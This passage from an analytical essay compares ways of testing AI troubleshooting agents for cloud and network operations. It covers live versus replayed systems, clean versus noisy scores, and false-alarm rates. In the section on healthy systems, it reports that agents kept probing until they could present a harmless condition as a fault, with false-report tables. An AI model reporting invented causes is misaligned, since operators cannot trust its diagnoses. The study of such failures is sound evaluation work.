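Researchers also disagree about whether a test should use a live system. Clark and colleagues argue that troubleshooting consists of forming hypotheses, probing the system and watching how it responds. Incomplete signals and changing conditions are part of production, so a test that holds them fixed leaves out the skills it ought to measure. SREGym's results on noise support this argument. The largest loss in the evaluation was in the repairs that Stratus made with Sonnet 4.6, and a test that uses recorded data can't measure repairs.

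The best argument for replay is that it gives every agent the same incident. According to *Cloud-OpsBench*, an injected fault can differ between live runs in severity, duration and the number of services it reaches, even with identical settings, because traffic, scheduling and retries differ. Repeating the runs makes the averages more reliable but never gives two agents identical evidence. Barton writes that when Datadog tried rerunning live investigations, the environments had changed, and nobody could repeat an investigation once its telemetry had expired.

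*Cloud-OpsBench* injects a fault into a real cluster, confirms that the expected failure has appeared, and stores the responses of 12 diagnostic tools. Cases average 599 stored responses for the smaller application and 1,708 for the larger one. The agent chooses a tool and a target, and receives the stored response. It has to decide where to look, which partly answers the objection that snapshots reduce troubleshooting to sorting through logs. But the agent can't change anything, and a query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result.

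Gopal and Krishnan extracted the anomalies from recorded failures once and gave the same anomalies to every version of their agent. Adding rules that a language model had drawn from the agent's work on one deployment raised the number of fully correct answers on another deployment from 11 to 28 out of 78. Easier noise can't explain that gain, because both versions had the same noise. In a live test with 78 runs per version, differences in noise might have explained part of the gain.

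Replay can also preserve noise that nobody designed, but only if the original system was noisy. *Cloud-OpsBench* keeps whatever noise was present when the fault occurred, but its software restores the cluster to a clean state before each injection, so it probably recorded little unrelated trouble. Datadog's snapshots come from real incidents and should contain more. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a 2026 survey, points out that fault injection gives researchers control but cannot reproduce the mix of incidents that arise on their own. The same presumably applies to injected noise.

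The two methods therefore answer different questions:

| Question about noise | Live system | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the diagnosis? | Yes, as an average over many runs | Yes, with the same noise for every agent |
| Does the agent notice when a disturbance ends? | Yes | Only if it ended within the recording |
| Does it spoil repairs? | Yes | No |
| Is one agent better than another, or did it have easier noise? | Only with many runs | Yes, apart from run-to-run variation |
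| What noise occurs in production? | No, if designers inject it | Partly, if the recordings come from production |

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines a live system with a recording. (Two of the researchers also worked on SREGym.) It injects about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, using a seeded schedule, then monitors the application for another 30 minutes. It starts the agent every two minutes without telling it when a fault begins, so the agent has to work out from a stream of alerts whether anything is wrong. The software records the whole run and scores it afterwards using fixed rules, so other researchers can repeat the scoring exactly, but they can't put a new agent into the same run.

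For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for naming the cause, and a third for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often completed the first two stages but almost never repaired a fault while it was still active.

On average, about six faults were active at a time. The agent was supposed to repair all of them, so none counts as background noise, but the others could distract it while it worked on one. Depending on the application, between 39 and 76 percent of alerts could belong to more than one active fault. The low score does not measure the effect of distraction, because there was no quiet version for comparison and the agent had very little time. The software removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whereas SREGym allows 30. Tian and colleagues say they designed the schedule to stress agents, not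 to match a typical hour in production.

Real faults in their test disappear by themselves, so an agent that followed the advice to wait and see whether a suspicious signal passes would dismiss some of them as noise.

### Interference or part of the job?

One can see noise as interference with a skill. On this view, an agent that can trace failed cart calls to a missing variable has that skill whether or not an unrelated pod restarts. The drop in its score under noise reflects poor working conditions, and the remedy is to improve them. Chen and colleagues took roughly this approach when they simplified the agents' interface. The main result should then be the score without noise, with the drop reported as a check on robustness.

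The alternative view is that diagnosis includes telling related signals from unrelated ones, so an agent that finds the cause only when nothing else is happening has mastered an easier task. Clark and colleagues build this view into their definition of a problem, and Barton's reasons for widening Datadog's snapshots imply it too. On this view, the noisy score should be the main result, and the clean score mainly shows how much a quiet test overstates the agent's ability.

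The choice between clean and noisy scores already affects how researchers cite these results. Tian and colleagues write that agents reach up to 72.6 percent in diagnosis and 78.5 percent in mitigation on SREGym. Both figures come from the clean condition. The best results under noise are 62.6 and 76.3 percent.

The noisy score is more useful to a company deciding whether to use an agent, provided the noise resembles its own, because the rest of its system will keep producing unrelated signals during an incident. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands retry storms learns more from the clean score. Some of the drop under noise may come from timeouts, which agents might still hit even if they were better at ignoring irrelevant signals.

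A buyer can also combine the two scores. Let C be an agent's clean success rate, N its noisy rate, and w the share of a company's incidents that coincide with noise like SREGym's. The expected success rate is

(1 − w) × C + w × N.

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 has an end-to-end rate of 54.8 percent without noise and 39.6 percent with it, compared with 53.3 and 45.9 percent for Codex. Stratus therefore has the higher expected rate of the two only if w, the share of incidents that are noisy, is below about 0.19. This threshold is rough because chance could explain both gaps between the two agents. None of the studies discussed here estimates w for a real company. Claude Code scored highest in both conditions, so it has the highest expected rate whatever the value of w.

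A 10-point drop is also hard to judge without knowing how much human engineers would lose. None of these studies tested engineers with and without noise, so the belief that people cope better is an assumption. If engineers also lost 10 points, the noise would have made the problems harder in general, and the drop would not be evidence of a weakness specific to agents.

### Random and chosen disturbances

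SREGym picks its disturbances at random, so its score under noise reflects their average effect. Suppose each run contains one of 20 equally likely disturbances, and an agent ignores 19 of them but always blames the twentieth for the failure. The noise would then mislead the agent in only 5 percent of runs. Someone who knew of this weakness and could choose the disturbance would mislead it every time.

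In general, if sᵢ is the agent's success rate under disturbance i and there are m equally likely disturbances, a random test estimates the average,

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/m,

while resistance to a chosen disturbance depends on the smallest sᵢ. A high average is compatible with a smallest value of zero. This follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental finding, because Clark and colleagues did not test their agents against disturbances chosen to mislead them. AgentNoiseBench's optimised noise comes closer, but not on operations tasks. The converse also holds, in that an agent that fails under carefully chosen noise may do perfectly well on an ordinary day.

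Deliberately misleading an agent does not always lower its score. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, tested three agents that troubleshoot computer networks, starting from a ticket that describes the problem. When the ticket blamed a healthy device for a real fault elsewhere, the agents scored an average of 0.957 out of 1, compared with 0.932 when the ticket was accurate. The agents could observe the real fault's symptoms, which contradicted the ticket. A misleading disturbance in the system itself might be harder to dismiss than a false ticket, because the agent would find real evidence of it.

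### When nothing is wrong

The same agents did worse when there was no fault to find. In 72 of the scenarios the network was healthy, but the ticket reported a problem. These are the shares of answered runs in which each agent reported a fault anyway:

| Agent | Model | False reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 of 210 | 24% |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 33 of 209 | 16% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 198 | 11% |

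Tseng and colleagues found that the agents disproved the reported symptom but kept probing until they found a harmless condition to present as the cause. SADE, which adds diagnostic playbooks and helper scripts, made more false reports than Claude Code on the same model, perhaps because the playbooks gave it more places to find something odd. The agents did worse with vague tickets, reporting a fault in 47 percent of answered runs when the ticket contained no device names or addresses.

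If most alerts are harmless, false reports can make up a large share of the faults an agent reports. Suppose a company receives 100 alerts, of which 20 come from real faults, and the agent finds all 20. If it also reports a fault for 24 percent of the other 80, it makes about 19 false reports, so nearly half of the faults it reports do not exist. If that rate is 11 percent, almost a third of its reports are still false.

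A test that always contains a fault can't show whether an agent raises false alarms on a healthy system. Every SREGym problem has at least one fault by definition, and *Cloud-OpsBench* accepts a case only after confirming that the fault is active. In the AIOpsLab preprint, Chen and colleagues tested detection on seven faults and no healthy system, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent, ahead of the best agent's 86. The later published version of AIOpsLab does include problems without a fault. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, also included a healthy system. Claude Code and another agent, HolmesGPT, raised no false alarms on it, but a third agent invented an incident.

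These healthy systems had no injected noise, so they don't show how often noise alone would lead an agent to report a fault. SREGym could test this by running its noise schedule without a fault. The agents would need to be able to answer that nothing requires repair, which the present checklist can't reward because it checks whether the diagnosis names the faulty component. The instructions should also be the same as in runs with a fault, or their wording would reveal the answer. Tian and colleagues' test already contains a suitable period. Their last fault should be gone within 12 minutes of the end of the injections, which leaves about 18 minutes when any new fault the agent reports is a false alarm. Their metrics don't include a separate false-alarm rate for that period.

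### What a useful report contains

A reader who wants to apply a noisy score to a real system needs more information than SREGym's evaluation provides, although it provides more than most:

| What to report | What it tells the reader | In SREGym's evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and noisy scores on the same problems | How much the noise cost | Yes |
| The kinds of noise and their schedule | Whether the noise resembles the reader's own system | Partly, without the schedules of individual runs |
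| Exposure | Whether slow agents met more noise than fast ones | No |
| Margins of error, paired by problem | Whether chance could explain the drop | No, but the charts allow it for end-to-end success |
| Several noise levels | Whether losses keep growing as noise increases | No, only one |
| Runs with noise and no fault | How often the agent raises a false alarm | No |
| Results for human engineers | Whether the drop is unusual | No |

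Researchers could report exposure and paired margins using the logs and scores from existing runs, but each extra noise level would take another 270 runs per agent at SREGym's current size.

The runs without a fault would cost less. If an agent's true false-alarm rate is 15 percent, about 200 independent runs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. Researchers should spread those runs over different applications and noise schedules, because repeating one quiet application 200 times would mostly measure how the agent reacts to that application's quirks.
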